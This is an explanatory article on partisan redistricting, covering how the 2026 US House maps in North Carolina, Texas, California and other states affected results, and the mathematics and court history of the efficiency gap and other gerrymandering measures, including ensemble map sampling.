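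In North Carolina the median change was about 17.4 points in margin, or 8.7 points in vote share. That would be just enough to take all seven units from a side that held them with 58.6 percent. When Trende wrote, six days after the election, Democrats led in ten of the state's 14 districts, the same number his method gave them under the old map. They later led in 11, pending recounts. *Gerrymandering is Dumb. Just Look at North Carolina* (Sawyer, 2026) reports that they won the 3rd district by 258 votes. Republicans had diluted their own support there to win the neighbouring 1st, but they lost both districts.

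If Trende's estimate for the old map is right, Republicans lost one seat in North Carolina because of the redraw. *How a GOP redistricting 'dummymander' in North Carolina backfired by 2 seats* (Wagner, 2026) puts the loss at two. Republicans fell from ten seats to three, so the swing caused most of their losses under either estimate.

In Texas, Republicans went from 25 seats to 24. They gained the redrawn 32nd district but lost the 15th and 23rd. Trende thinks they would probably have lost those two under the old lines too, since the new lines had not weakened Republicans there. If so, the new map gained them a seat even though their total fell. He also thinks they might have lost two more Florida seats under the old map. In Tennessee, he expected the new map to gain them the 9th district but lose them another seat that the old lines would have kept safe.

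Democrats gained all five seats that California's new map targeted, but the new lines may account for only one of those gains, or none. Trende estimates that the swing alone would have cut Republicans from nine seats to five under the old lines, and possibly to four. Republicans won four under the new lines.

Utah's new map may have helped Republicans, who opposed it. The old map spread Salt Lake City's Democrats over four Republican districts, and the judge's new map packed them into one. Democrats won that district by 47 points, but Republicans kept the other three by fairly narrow margins. Trende estimates that Republicans could have lost three seats under the old map instead of one.

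Two maps that state senators rejected might have failed more badly. According to CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?*, Republicans wanted to win all nine seats in Indiana and all seven in South Carolina. The article cites an analysis by the Cook Political Report, an election forecaster, which found that Democrats might have won as many as eight seats in Indiana and six in South Carolina.

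These estimates are rough. Trende applies one swing to a whole state, and he acknowledges that different districts could have produced different candidates and turnout. Incumbents may also have lost some of their personal support when the maps gave them new voters.

Analysts disagree about whether the new map in Ohio, where Republicans won fewer than half the seats, backfired. Hunt thinks it may have, but the *New York Times*, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that only North Carolina's map seemed to have backfired, "if only barely". Rakich concludes that Republicans won several more House seats overall than they would have under the 2024 maps. Before the election, the Harvard statistician Kosuke Imai had predicted that they would do worse without the redrawing, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*.

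The new lines helped Republicans nationally, but the effect was small compared with the swing to Democrats. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) calculated in June that Democrats would need to improve on Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 4.9 points to win a majority, up from 3.1 before the redrawing. A four-point improvement would therefore have won them the House under the old lines but not under the new ones. They improved by much more than that, so the redrawing did not decide who controlled the House.

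It is also too early to call North Carolina's map a mistake, since the state is due to use it again in 2028 and 2030. RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026) quotes Rakich's calculation that Republicans would have won ten of the 14 seats if the Democratic lead had been five points lower in every race. Democrats would still have won the national vote by about nine points. A shift of 2.5 points in vote share would therefore have changed who won seven seats. That is a large risk, but a party could reasonably take it if it wants the most seats over several elections.

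It makes less sense as a way to protect a majority in a single midterm. The president's party had lost House seats in every midterm for two decades, so Republicans had good reason to expect voters to shift against them in 2026. Owen and Grofman would advise a party that mainly wants to keep control to hold fewer districts by wider margins.

Wisconsin's former state legislative map shows that boundaries can preserve a party's majority even when voters swing heavily to its opponents. In 2026 the Democratic candidate for governor won by 54 percent to 46, and Democrats took the State Assembly by 53 seats to 46 under a map adopted in 2024. The Election Law Clinic at Harvard Law School and Law Forward, a Wisconsin legal group, modelled the same election in the old Republican-drawn districts and found that Republicans would have won by 61 seats to 38, according to Truthout's *Wisconsin's Former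 GOP Gerrymandered Maps Would Have Blocked Democratic "Blue Wave"* (2026). Both groups want to ban partisan gerrymandering, and the exact figure depends on their model, but Democrats would have needed 12 more seats than the model gave them to win a majority.

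## What does the efficiency gap measure?

In 2015, twelve Democratic voters sued to overturn the Wisconsin State Assembly map that Republicans had drawn in 2011. Part of their evidence was a new measure called the *efficiency gap*, which is the difference between the two parties' wasted votes, divided by all votes cast. A *wasted vote* is a vote for the loser in a district, or a vote for the winner beyond half of the district's votes.

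Stephanopoulos and McGhee, in *Partisan Gerrymandering and the Efficiency Gap* (2015), illustrate the efficiency gap with ten districts of 100 voters each. Party A wins three districts by 70 votes to 30 and five by 54 to 46, and loses two by 35 to 65. It wastes 20 votes in each 70–30 district, 4 in each 54–46 district and all 35 in each district it loses, for a total of 150. Party B wastes 350. The difference is 200 votes out of 1,000, a gap of 20 percent in A's favour. A successful gerrymander leaves the opposing party with more wasted votes because its cracked voters lose their districts and its packed voters win theirs by more than they need.

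They designed the efficiency gap for judges. In a 2006 Texas case, several Supreme Court justices had shown interest in partisan symmetry, the idea that a map should turn votes into seats on the same terms for both parties. Justice Anthony Kennedy was wary of partisan bias, the measure before the Court, because it relies on a hypothetical election. To calculate it, analysts shift the vote equally in every district until the parties tie statewide, and then count the seats. In the ten-district example, they would take five points from A in every district, and A would lose the five districts it had won with 54 percent. A would keep only three of its eight seats, so partisan bias would show a map tilted against A.

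The efficiency gap is calculated only from the votes people cast. It does not account for the mapmaker's intent, because Stephanopoulos and McGhee call any map with sufficiently lopsided effects a gerrymander.

### Vote lean and seat lean

When turnout is the same in every district, there is no need to count wasted votes district by district. Suppose people cast N votes in k districts, so that each district has N/k. Party A receives V_A votes in all and wins w_A districts. It wastes every vote in the districts it loses, and all but N/(2k) of its votes in each district it wins. Therefore

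A's wasted votes = V_A − w_A × N/(2k),

and the same holds for B. Subtracting B's wasted votes from A's and dividing by N gives

efficiency gap = (V_A − V_B)/N − ½ × (w_A − w_B)/k.

Bernstein and Duchin (2017), in *A Formula Goes to Court*, call the first fraction A's vote lean and the second its seat lean. The gap is the vote lean minus half the seat lean. It is positive when A wastes more votes and the map works against it, and negative when the map favours A. (Stephanopoulos and McGhee use the opposite sign.) In the ten-district example, A has 55 percent of the votes and 80 percent of the seats, so the gap is 0.1 − ½ × 0.6 = −0.2, as before.

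The formula has no term for individual districts. A mapmaker can pack and crack voters heavily without affecting the gap, as long as each party's seat total stays the same. Bernstein and Duchin draw three maps of an evenly divided state with six districts. Two of them give each party three seats and have a gap of zero, although one packs and cracks both parties' supporters. The third gives party A five seats and has a gap of −1/3. The gap therefore reflects packing and cracking only when they change the number of seats each party wins, although Stephanopoulos and McGhee present it as a summary of all the packing and cracking in a map.

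The efficiency gap is zero when a party's seat share exceeds 50 percent by twice as much as its vote share does. A party with 55 percent of the vote would then have 60 percent of the seats, and a party with 60 percent would have 70. The size of the gap is the difference between a party's actual seat share and that level. In the ten-district example, A has eight seats but would have six if the gap were zero.

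### The 8 percent threshold

Stephanopoulos and McGhee calculated the gap for state houses and the larger states' congressional delegations in elections from 1972 to 2012. A gap of 8 percent put a state house map among the most lopsided 12 percent. They proposed that courts presume a state house map unconstitutional if its gap reaches that level, and a congressional map unconstitutional if its gap reaches two seats.

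A map over the threshold would not fail automatically. Analysts would first shift the vote by up to 5.5 points in each direction, or 7.5 for Congress, to see whether the gap kept favouring the same party. The state could then try to show that the gap resulted from a legitimate policy, such as keeping towns whole, or that its political geography made the gap unavoidable.

Tapp's example of a state with 50 voters and five districts shows why those further steps matter. Red has 30 voters and blue has 20, so red's vote lean is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 under every map.

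| Seats for red | Seats for blue | Half of red's seat lean | Efficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.3 |

Blue cannot win more than three districts, so these are all the possible results, and every one of them is over 8 percent. The proportional map, with three seats for red and two for blue, counts as unfair to red. It is exactly as far from zero as the map that leaves blue with a single seat. (Under the two-seat rule for Congress, none of the four would be over the line, because even a gap of 0.3 is only one and a half seats out of five.)

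### Proportional results

When seats are proportional to votes, the larger party's lead in seat share equals its lead in vote share, and the efficiency gap is half that lead. The gap for a proportional result therefore exceeds 8 percent when the larger party has more than 58 percent of the vote.

Stephanopoulos and McGhee accept this consequence. Elections in single-member districts tend to give the leading party a bonus, meaning a larger share of seats than of votes, and political scientists had never settled how large it should be. Equalizing wasted votes sets it at two extra points of seats for each extra point of votes. Bernstein and Duchin regard this fixed ratio as the most serious flaw in the measure. The fact that such bonuses occur in real elections does not make them fair, and it is hard to see why a party with 60 percent of the vote deserves 70 percent of the seats rather than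 60 or 65.

In *Symposium*, an essay published while the Wisconsin case was before the Supreme Court, McGhee replies that the gap is a measure, not a legal test, and that leaving out other factors doesn't make it wrong. In his view, how tightly the two-for-one ratio constrains a state depends on the threshold that judges choose. If they allow 8 percent either way, a party with 55 percent of the vote may hold anything from 52 to 68 percent of the seats, which includes a proportional share. But at 60 percent of the vote, the permitted range is 62 to 78 percent, which excludes a proportional share. The reply is also in tension with the 2015 article, where he and Stephanopoulos call the gap a measure of "undeserved seat share", because that phrase implies a judgment about how many seats a party should have.

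The trial court in Wisconsin instead required proof that the mapmakers meant to discriminate. Under that test, a proportional map with a high efficiency gap would survive if it was adopted in good faith, but only because the evidence of intent would override the gap.

### Majorities that lose

The gap can also be small when the majority loses. Suppose a party wins 51 percent of the votes and 49 percent of the seats. This is a reversal, but the vote lean is 0.02 and the seat lean is −0.02, so the gap is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03, well under the threshold. A party can win almost 54 percent of the vote and still fall short of half the seats with a gap below 0.08. A party with 60 percent of both votes and seats has a larger gap, 0.1, even though the majority wins.

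This happens because every seat has the same effect on the gap, including the one that decides who controls the chamber. Stephanopoulos and McGhee don't give that seat special weight because many legislatures need more than a simple majority to raise taxes, and because a state's congressional seats count towards a majority in Washington whichever party leads within the state. McGhee adds that anyone interested in whether a majority is entrenched should measure that separately. Someone who worries that gerrymandering can put the less popular side in power would therefore need a second measure.

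### Close races

A small swing can change the gap greatly. The side that wins eight of ten equal units with 41 percent of the vote has a gap of −0.48, far over the threshold in its own favour. If it loses all eight after a 1.3-point swing, the gap is +0.29. By this measure, the same boundaries have changed from an extreme gerrymander for that side to an extreme one against it. Bernstein and Duchin point out that a late trend in an election full of close races could have this effect on a map that nobody had rigged. They also cite the legal scholar Benjamin Cover's argument that this sensitivity discourages even honest mapmakers from drawing competitive districts.

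McGhee replies that the advantage itself is volatile, and that courts should want to know this before they intervene. This is partly right, because the side in the example does win eight seats and then none. But it also means that a single election is weak evidence about a map. Stephanopoulos and McGhee report that a map's gap in one election is a fairly weak predictor of its gap in the next.

In 2012, seven congressional maps had efficiency gaps of at least two seats, all favouring Republicans. The proposed rule includes a sensitivity test, which checks whether plausible shifts in the vote could reverse the gap. They could have done so in Michigan, North Carolina and Texas, so the rule would have presumed only the maps of Florida, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia unlawful.

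The test has two drawbacks. It brings back the hypothetical elections that the gap was supposed to avoid, although Stephanopoulos and McGhee use smaller shifts than partisan bias often needs and don't use them to calculate the gap itself. It also could pass a plan that wins many seats by thin margins, because a modest swing could erase those margins, yet fail a plan that wins fewer seats more safely.

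### Safe districts

Half of the votes in a two-party district are wasted, whatever the result. The parties waste equal shares, a quarter of the votes each, only when the winner takes 75 percent. A map made up only of 75–25 districts therefore has a gap of zero, no matter how many districts each party wins. Bernstein and Duchin object that the measure treats only landslide districts as perfectly neutral.

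This objection is less damaging than it sounds, at least when turnout is equal across districts. The gap then depends only on total votes and seats, so a mapmaker cannot change it by replacing 60–40 districts with 75–25 districts if the totals stay the same. McGhee would again say that competitiveness is separate and needs its own measure. The objection does show that a low gap is not evidence of competitive elections.

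*Quantifying Partisan Gerrymandering* (Cover, 2018) describes how two parties could carve a state into safe seats, with the larger party winning 75 percent of the seats on 59 percent of the vote. That majority is enough to override a governor's veto, but the efficiency gap is only 7 percent, because a gap of zero would already give the party 68 percent of the seats.

### Lopsided states and small ones

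A party with 75 percent of the vote must win every seat for the efficiency gap to be zero. Above 75 percent, the formula shows a bias against the party even if it wins every seat, and above 79 percent, the gap exceeds the threshold on every possible map.

Stephanopoulos and McGhee answer that a party almost never wins more than 75 percent of the statewide vote. They found no such case in state legislative elections since 1982 and only 18 among 800 congressional elections, all of them in the South or in states with fewer than four districts. An analyst can exclude those elections.

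Less extreme states can also have a gap that the mapmaker did not cause. If Massachusetts Democrats win all nine congressional seats with 70 percent of the vote, the gap is 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 in their favour. Yet Duchin found elections there in which no collection of towns or precincts could have formed a Republican district. The proposed rule guards against blaming the mapmaker in two ways. This gap is worth less than one seat, which is under the congressional threshold, and the state could argue that no map would have made it smaller.

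The number of seats also limits how close the gap can get to zero. One seat changes the gap by 1/k, or 0.2 in a state with five districts, while the permitted range from −0.08 to +0.08 is only 0.16 wide. Every possible gap can therefore fall outside the range, as happens in the 50-voter state. With seven or more districts, at least one possible seat count gives a gap within the range, unless one party has over three quarters of the vote. Bernstein and Duchin counted 21 states with four or fewer congressional districts. Stephanopoulos and McGhee studied congressional maps only in states that had at least eight districts at some point during the period they covered. This avoids the problem but leaves much of the country without a usable measure for Congress.

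### Unequal turnout

All of these calculations assume equal turnout. McGhee says the gap also works when turnout varies and satisfies what he calls the efficiency principle, which requires a measure to show that a party is better off if it wins more seats without winning more votes. Veomett (2018), in *The Efficiency Gap, Voter Turnout, and the Efficiency Principle*, proves that the gap can violate this principle.

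Her counterexample has two elections in ten districts. In the first, 100 people vote in every district, and each party wins five districts by 52 to 48. In the second, party A wins six districts by 52 to 48 and loses the other four, where 150 people vote, by 78 to 72. A has exactly half the votes both times, but its share of the seats rises from 50 to 60 percent. The gap is zero in both elections because the two parties waste the same number of votes (300 each in the second). It does not reflect A's extra seat because A also wastes more votes in the high-turnout districts it loses.

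Let s be A's share of the seats, and let ρ be the average turnout in the districts A loses divided by the average turnout in those it wins. With the sign convention used above, Veomett's general formula is

efficiency gap = vote lean − ½ × seat lean + s(1 − s)(ρ − 1) / (s + ρ(1 − s)).

When ρ is 1, the last term is zero. In her second election, s is 0.6 and ρ is 1.5, so the term is 0.1, which cancels the −0.1 from the seat lean.

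A ratio of 1.5 is realistic. In the 2016 congressional elections in Texas, an average of about 263,000 people voted in the districts Republicans won and 178,000 in those Democrats won, a ratio of 1.475. If the parties had split the statewide vote evenly at that ratio, Democrats would have needed about 60 percent of the seats for a gap of zero. Veomett also proves that a party with between one quarter and three quarters of the vote can win almost any share of the seats with a gap of zero. Her most extreme example, in which a party wins nine of ten seats with 27 percent of the vote, needs 647 voters in one district and three in each of the others. It shows a weakness in the formula, though such an election is unlikely.

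Veomett advises against using a fixed cutoff such as 8 percent, and against comparing gaps between states or periods with different turnout patterns. She reports that McGhee has acknowledged the problem elsewhere and suggested defining the gap by seat lean and vote lean alone. That restores the efficiency principle but drops wasted votes, which were the rationale for the measure. The remaining rule is that a party's seat lean should be twice its vote lean.

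Even with this change, voter suppression can make a gerrymander look milder when seats are measured against votes, as Cover warns. If fewer of a party's supporters manage to vote, its vote share falls, and its small number of seats looks closer to what it earned.

### Changing the formula

Tapp (2017), in *A Relative Efficiency Gap Formula for Measuring Political Gerrymandering*, proposes comparing the fraction of its own votes that each party wastes. The smaller party has fewer votes to waste, so equal fractions are arguably a fairer standard than equal numbers. With equal turnout, the relative gap is

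½ × (B's seat share / B's vote share − A's seat share / A's vote share),

which is zero when seats are proportional to votes. Tapp suggests a threshold of 0.16, because the relative gap is about twice the ordinary one when the parties are nearly level.

In the 50-voter state, the relative gap is +0.42 if red wins two seats, 0 if it wins three, −0.42 if it wins four and −0.83 if it wins five. The proportional map is now the only one that passes, which is closer to most people's idea of fairness. The change does not help with reversals, since a party with 51 percent of the votes and 49 percent of the seats has a relative gap of only 0.04. It makes Massachusetts look much worse, because a party that wins no seats wastes all of its votes. When one party wins 70 percent of the vote and all nine seats, the relative gap is −0.71, even if geography ruled out any other result. Tapp's legal objection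 to a simpler proportional measure also applies here, because the Supreme Court has said that a lack of proportional representation is not enough to prove unconstitutional discrimination.

Others would change the definition of a surplus vote. Judge William Griesbach, who sat on the Wisconsin trial court, compared a district to a baseball game. A team that wins 8 to 2 needed only three runs, so he thought it had five to spare. The original definition counts from half the total, which gives three. His comparison overlooks that districts must stay equal in population, so a mapmaker who moves a voter out has to move another in. A party that leads 70 to 30 can exchange 20 of its supporters for opponents before the district is tied, which matches the original definition's count of surplus votes.

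Cover nevertheless thinks it is worth exploring a version that, like Tapp's, counts the full margin of victory as surplus and compares shares of wasted votes. Counting the full margin without comparing shares would make the winner's bonus larger, because a zero gap would then require a seat lean three times the vote lean.

### Wisconsin in court

Wisconsin suited the original measure well. The parties had nearly equal support, so the dispute over proportionality hardly mattered, and with 99 Assembly seats the gap could take many values. The Supreme Court's *Gill v. Whitford* (2018) gives the votes and seats for the first two elections under the 2011 map, and Tapp gives those for the third. The formula for equal turnout, with Republicans as party A, then gives the gaps.

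| Election | Republican votes | Republican seats | Efficiency gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | 48.6% | 60 of 99 | −0.13 |
| 2014 | 52% | 63 of 99 | −0.10 |
| 2016 | 52% | 65% | −0.11 |

Bernstein and Duchin report the same range, 0.10 to 0.13 in favour of Republicans, from the plaintiffs' evidence. They and Cover criticised the gap but still considered it useful in a state like this one. The 2012 election was also a reversal, and the gap was large that year because Republicans won far more than a bare majority of seats.

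The plaintiffs also had evidence of intent. The mapmakers had tested draft maps for their partisan effects, and a political scientist who helped them projected that Democrats would need 54 percent of the vote to win a majority under the final version. The state's experts argued that Democrats were at a disadvantage anyway because so many of them live in Milwaukee and Madison. In 2016 the trial court agreed that geography gave Republicans a modest advantage but found that it could not explain an advantage this large. The judges struck down the map by two votes to one. They asked whether the map was meant to weaken votes on the basis of party, whether it did so, and whether legitimate aims could justify it. According to Cover, the majority treated the gap as strong supporting evidence without adopting the plaintiffs' proposed rule.

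The Supreme Court set the judgment aside on 18 June 2018 without deciding whether the map was lawful. The vote was 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Gill v. Whitford*. The justices held that the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the personal injury that a federal lawsuit requires. The efficiency gap does not show that injury because it is a single figure for the whole state, while packing and cracking harm voters through the districts they live in.

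Chief Justice John Roberts compared two plaintiffs whose situations the efficiency gap could not distinguish. William Whitford lived in a Madison district that was about 82 percent Democratic under both the Republican map and the plaintiffs' alternative, so the map had not changed the value of his vote. Mary Lynne Donohue lived in Sheboygan, where she said the mapmakers had deliberately cracked Democratic voters. Bernstein and Duchin's algebra reduces the gap to a formula that uses only statewide votes and seats, so it cannot show which voters a map has harmed.

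The Court sent the case back so that the plaintiffs could try to prove individual harm. In a concurring opinion, Justice Elena Kagan wrote that if they succeeded, they could still use statewide evidence and ask for a statewide remedy. The efficiency gap could then have remained relevant. But a year later, the Court ruled 5–4 in *Rucho v Common Cause* that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

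## How else can deliberately biased boundaries be detected?

Some states prohibit partisan gerrymandering, and their courts still hear such cases after *Rucho*. Redistricting commissions and members of the public also score maps, often on free websites. Besides the efficiency gap, they can use several other measures that reduce a map and a set of votes to one number. They can also compare the map with thousands of alternatives that a computer draws under the same rules.

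### Four more measures

In the plan that gives blue a majority of the seats in Tapp's 50-voter state, red receives 40, 40, 40, 90 and 90 percent of the vote in the five districts. Red wins 60 percent of the overall vote but only two seats.

*Partisan bias*, the measure that Justice Kennedy was wary of, is how far a party's seat share would be from 50 percent if the statewide vote were tied. Subtracting ten points from red's vote share in every district produces a tie and leaves red with 30, 30, 30, 80 and 80 percent. Red still wins two of the five seats, or 40 percent, so the bias is 10 points against red.

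The *mean–median difference* is a party's share in its median district minus its average share across all districts. Red's median is 40 percent and its average is 60, so the difference is −20 points. To win the median district, and with it a majority of seats, red would need ten more points in every district. That would bring its overall share to 70 percent, which exceeds half by 20 points, the size of the mean–median difference.

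*Declination*, which the mathematician Gregory Warrington introduced, looks for packing and cracking in a graph of district vote shares. *Don't Trust a Single Gerrymandering Metric* (Ratliff, Somersille and Veomett, 2024) explains the construction. The districts are plotted as points at equal distances along a line of length 1, from red's worst to its best, with red's vote share as the height. One line connects the average position of the districts red loses to the point on the 50 percent level where losses give way to wins. A second line connects that point to the average position of the districts red wins. In the example, red loses narrowly and wins by a lot, so the first line slopes at about 18 degrees and the second at about 63. Dividing the difference of 45 degrees by 90 gives a declination of 0.5 against red, on a scale that runs to 1. Declination is undefined when one party wins every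 seat.

The *GEO metric* (Geography and Election Outcome) also depends on which districts are neighbours. It counts how many more districts a party could make competitive by exchanging votes with neighbouring districts, without giving up any it already wins. A high score means the map leaves the party a lot of room for improvement. Red has 40 points to spare in each of its two districts. If these border the other three, and the method's limits on exchanges allow it, red could bring all three up to 50 percent and would score 3. Blue has only 30 total spare points and would need 40 to draw level in one of red's districts, so it scores 0.

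These measures can disagree about the same map. *Geometry, Inference, Complexity, and Democracy* (Ellenberg, 2020) gives four plans for a state with 60 purple voters, 40 orange voters and five equal districts. In the table, a positive value indicates an advantage for purple.

| Purple's share by district (%) | Seats (purple–orange) | Partisan bias | Mean–median difference | Declination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
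| 75, 75, 75, 40, 35 | 3–2 | +0.1 | +15 points | −0.09 |
| 45, 45, 45, 85, 80 | 2–3 | −0.1 | −15 points | −0.54 |
| 70, 70, 65, 55, 40 | 4–1 | +0.1 | +5 points | +0.27 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 5–0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Partisan bias and the mean–median difference measure partisan symmetry, so they are zero when a map treats the parties alike, even if the winner's share of seats is much larger than its share of votes. Ellenberg points out that only one of the four plans is symmetric, the one in which purple wins every seat. Under that plan, orange would also win every seat if it had 60 percent of the vote. The proportional plan is not symmetric because purple would still win three of the five seats if the vote were tied.

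Symmetry does protect against reversals in a way that a small efficiency gap does not. If turnout is equal across districts and the mean–median difference in an election is zero, a party with more than half the vote also has more than half in the median district, so it wins most of the seats.

### What the symmetry measures miss

The same protection does not determine how many seats the majority wins. *Bounds and Bugs* (DeFord and Veomett, 2025) proves that with equal turnout, a party with between half and three quarters of the vote can win any share of the seats from half to all while both symmetry measures are zero.

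Partisan bias can also have opposite signs in two elections with the same overall vote share and seat count. DeFord and Veomett construct two elections in which a party wins nine of ten districts with 60 percent of the vote. In the first, it gets 37 percent in one district, 61 in eight and 75 in the last. Nine districts are above the party's average, so the bias is 0.4 in its favour. In the second, it gets 49 percent in one district, 59 in eight and 79 in the last. Only one district is above the party's average, so the bias is 0.4 against it. The sign changes because the party's share in the eight similar districts is one point above its average in the first election and one point below it in the second.

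These elections are invented, but people rely on the measures in practice. DeFord and Veomett report that researchers at Princeton advised Michigan's redistricting commission to keep the mean–median difference small. A bill that the US House of Representatives passed in 2021 listed the mean–median difference, declination and the efficiency gap among the possible tests for a biased congressional map.

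### Searching for extreme maps that pass

Ratliff and colleagues tested whether a mapmaker could win as many seats as possible while keeping a measure within apparently reasonable limits. They used *short bursts*, a search method other researchers had developed to find maps with many districts where minority groups form a majority. Starting from one map, a computer makes ten random changes in a row, each producing a new map. It then starts the next burst from whichever of these maps gives the chosen party the most seats. Each run had 5,000 steps, and they completed ten runs for most combinations of map, party and measure.

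They applied the search to the congressional, state house and state senate maps of Massachusetts, Michigan, Oklahoma, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Texas, using the votes from one statewide election in each state. They based the limits on the 8 percent threshold for the efficiency gap, which is 16 percent of that measure's largest possible value. They allowed the same fraction for the other measures: 0.08 either way for the mean–median difference, and 0.16 for declination and for the difference between the parties' GEO scores divided by the number of districts. The table gives the most seats they found for each party on four of the 18 maps.

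| Map and number of seats | Party | No limit | Efficiency gap | Declination | GEO | Mean–median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas, Congress (36) | Democratic | 16 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| | Republican | 34 | 30 | 31 | 31 | 34 |
| Pennsylvania, Congress (18) | Democratic | 11 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| | Republican | 15 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Michigan, Congress (13) | Democratic | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
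| | Republican | 12 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Pennsylvania, state house (203) | Democratic | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| | Republican | 145 | 123 | 120 | 130 | 145 |

The limit on the mean–median difference almost never reduced a party's seat count. The other limits usually did, but each failed to do so on at least one map. In Pennsylvania's state house, Ratliff and colleagues found single maps that gave Democrats all 98 seats and passed all four tests, so combining the measures does not solve the problem.

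They conclude that every one of the measures can be gamed. This is true by their definition, but the Pennsylvania result is less alarming than it sounds. Ninety-eight seats are a minority of the chamber, in a state they describe as having no clear lean. The limits did not reduce the number of seats Democrats could win there because even the best map found for Democrats was not very lopsided in their favour. Three of the limits each lowered the best Republican result in the same chamber by between 15 and 25 seats. The search also finds good maps rather than proven maximums. In three cases, it found a map with one more seat under a limit than without one.

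A second test was whether a measure's value rises as a party wins more seats. It did for the efficiency gap, declination and GEO, but generally not for the mean–median difference. In Texas, the search produced maps with anywhere from 7 to 16 Democratic seats, all within the limits for the mean–median difference. Maps with 8 seats and maps with 16 could both have a value of about −0.003. Tightening the limits would therefore rule out some extreme maps under the other three measures but would do almost nothing under this one. DeFord and Veomett found that partisan bias, another measure, failed in the same way on maps from the same six states.

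Even for the three better measures, it is hard to say how tight the limits should be. When Ratliff and colleagues drew 20,000 maps of Pennsylvania's state house without favouring either party, none had an efficiency gap that favoured Democrats. Setting the same limit on either side of zero therefore gives Republicans room that Democrats cannot use. Setting a different limit for each party could look unfair, and choosing those limits would require thousands of maps, which removes the advantage of a simple formula. For people who can't produce those maps, Ratliff and colleagues recommend the GEO metric, but they are not neutral because all three researchers helped to invent it.

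### Compact districts and small efficiency gaps

In some states, no reasonably shaped map has a small efficiency gap. Alexeev and Mixon (2017) prove in *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering* that no method of drawing districts can meet three requirements at once for every possible arrangement of voters, however loose the standards are. The districts must have roughly equal numbers of voters, their Polsby–Popper scores must not be too low, and the efficiency gap must stay some fixed amount below its maximum of one half whenever the parties have nearly equal support.

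The proof relies on the same effect that makes compact majority-minority districts rare. If voters are evenly mixed on a fine enough grid, with party A slightly ahead in every square, party B can gain only along a district's boundary. A compact district has too little boundary for those gains to overcome A's lead inside, so A wins every compact district of the required size. B wastes all its votes and A wastes hardly any, which brings the gap close to one half.

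The paper's illustration has an eight-by-eight grid with five A voters and four B voters in each square. A procedure that ignores party and cuts along short straight lines produces five tidy districts with scores above 0.70. A wins all five although B has 44 percent of the vote, and the gap is over 38 percent. Drawing five districts by hand to follow clusters of B voters reduces the gap to about 2 percent, but it also lowers the worst district's score to about 0.12.

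Alexeev and Mixon accept that such an even mixture may be unlikely in practice. If one party's voters lived in the west of a state and the other's in the east, it would be easy to draw compact districts with a small gap. The theorem therefore shows that a court could not impose all three requirements everywhere without first checking where voters live, but not that the requirements conflict in any particular state. The same problem arises under any rule that forbids a narrow majority from winning every seat, including proportionality. The mean–median difference avoids this problem only because its value can be zero when one party wins every seat.

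### Drawing thousands of maps

A fixed standard such as an efficiency gap of zero may be impossible to meet, so many researchers instead compare a state's actual map with what is typical for that state. They use a computer to draw a large sample of lawful maps, called an *ensemble*, and see where the actual map falls within it. They use a sample because a state has far too many possible maps to list, unlike the nine-voter example with its 280 partitions.

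DeFord, Duchin and Solomon (2019), in *Recombination*, introduced a widely used way to move from one map to the next. The program represents each precinct as a point and links the points of neighbouring precincts. It then merges two adjoining districts. As *A Cycle Walk for Sampling Measures on Spanning Forests for Redistricting* (2025) explains, the program draws a random *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects every precinct in the merged area without forming a loop. Removing any link from the tree leaves two connected groups of precincts, and the program picks a link whose removal gives the groups nearly equal populations. These groups become the two new districts. Repeating the step thousands of times on different pairs of districts changes the whole map.

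The program keeps the votes, the precincts and the number of districts fixed. It also enforces the rules the researcher has chosen, such as equal population, connected districts and few split counties. For every sampled map, it adds up the same precinct votes within the new boundaries and counts the seats each party would win. If the actual map gives a party 13 seats and only a handful of the sampled maps give it that many, the actual map is an outlier. A map whose result is near the middle of the range is not an outlier, even if that result is far from proportional.

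Ratliff and colleagues made ensembles of 20,000 maps for each of their 18 cases. Pennsylvania's 2011 congressional map, which the state's supreme court later struck down, was an outlier on the number of Democratic seats, the efficiency gap, declination and GEO, but not on the mean–median difference. Three other maps were outliers only on the mean–median difference.

None of the measures worked better than counting seats. For the efficiency gap, this follows from the formula for equal turnout, because every map in an ensemble uses the same votes.

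*A Comparison of Metrics For The Identification of Partisan Gerrymandering* (Seetharaman, 2021) reached a similar ranking from ten elections. Partisan bias gave three wrong answers and the mean–median difference gave two, while the efficiency gap and declination gave none in the seven elections where they applied. This support is weak because most of the "right" answers came from earlier studies rather than court findings. Seetharaman also tested whether each map differed from the ensemble's average, but with thousands of maps in that average, the test can flag even a small, unremarkable difference.

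### Where voters live

Ensembles can reveal a bias that comes from where people live. American Democrats are concentrated in cities, where they win some districts by far more votes than they need. A mapmaker who follows city and county lines can pack Democrats this way without trying to. The political scientists Jowei Chen and Jonathan Rodden described this effect in 2013 as "unintentional gerrymandering".

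North Carolina's map for the 2022 election shows how this works. *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (Kenny, McCartan and colleagues, 2022) found that neutral maps usually placed a whole district inside the county that contains Charlotte. The actual map, which came from the state supreme court, instead split the city down the middle and joined each half to suburbs, creating two Democratic districts.

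A party can also lose seats because its supporters are spread too evenly, as Republicans are in Massachusetts. Duchin and her colleagues tested for this by ranking towns by the Republican lead per resident and adding them one at a time, starting with the most Republican. They stopped when adding another town would have ended the Republican majority. If these towns together had fewer people than a congressional district, no Republican district was possible. In the 2008 Senate election, the Republican Jeff Beatty won 32 percent of the two-party vote. Under the formula for equal units, he could have won up to five of nine districts, but with the actual towns and precincts of Massachusetts, he could not have won any.

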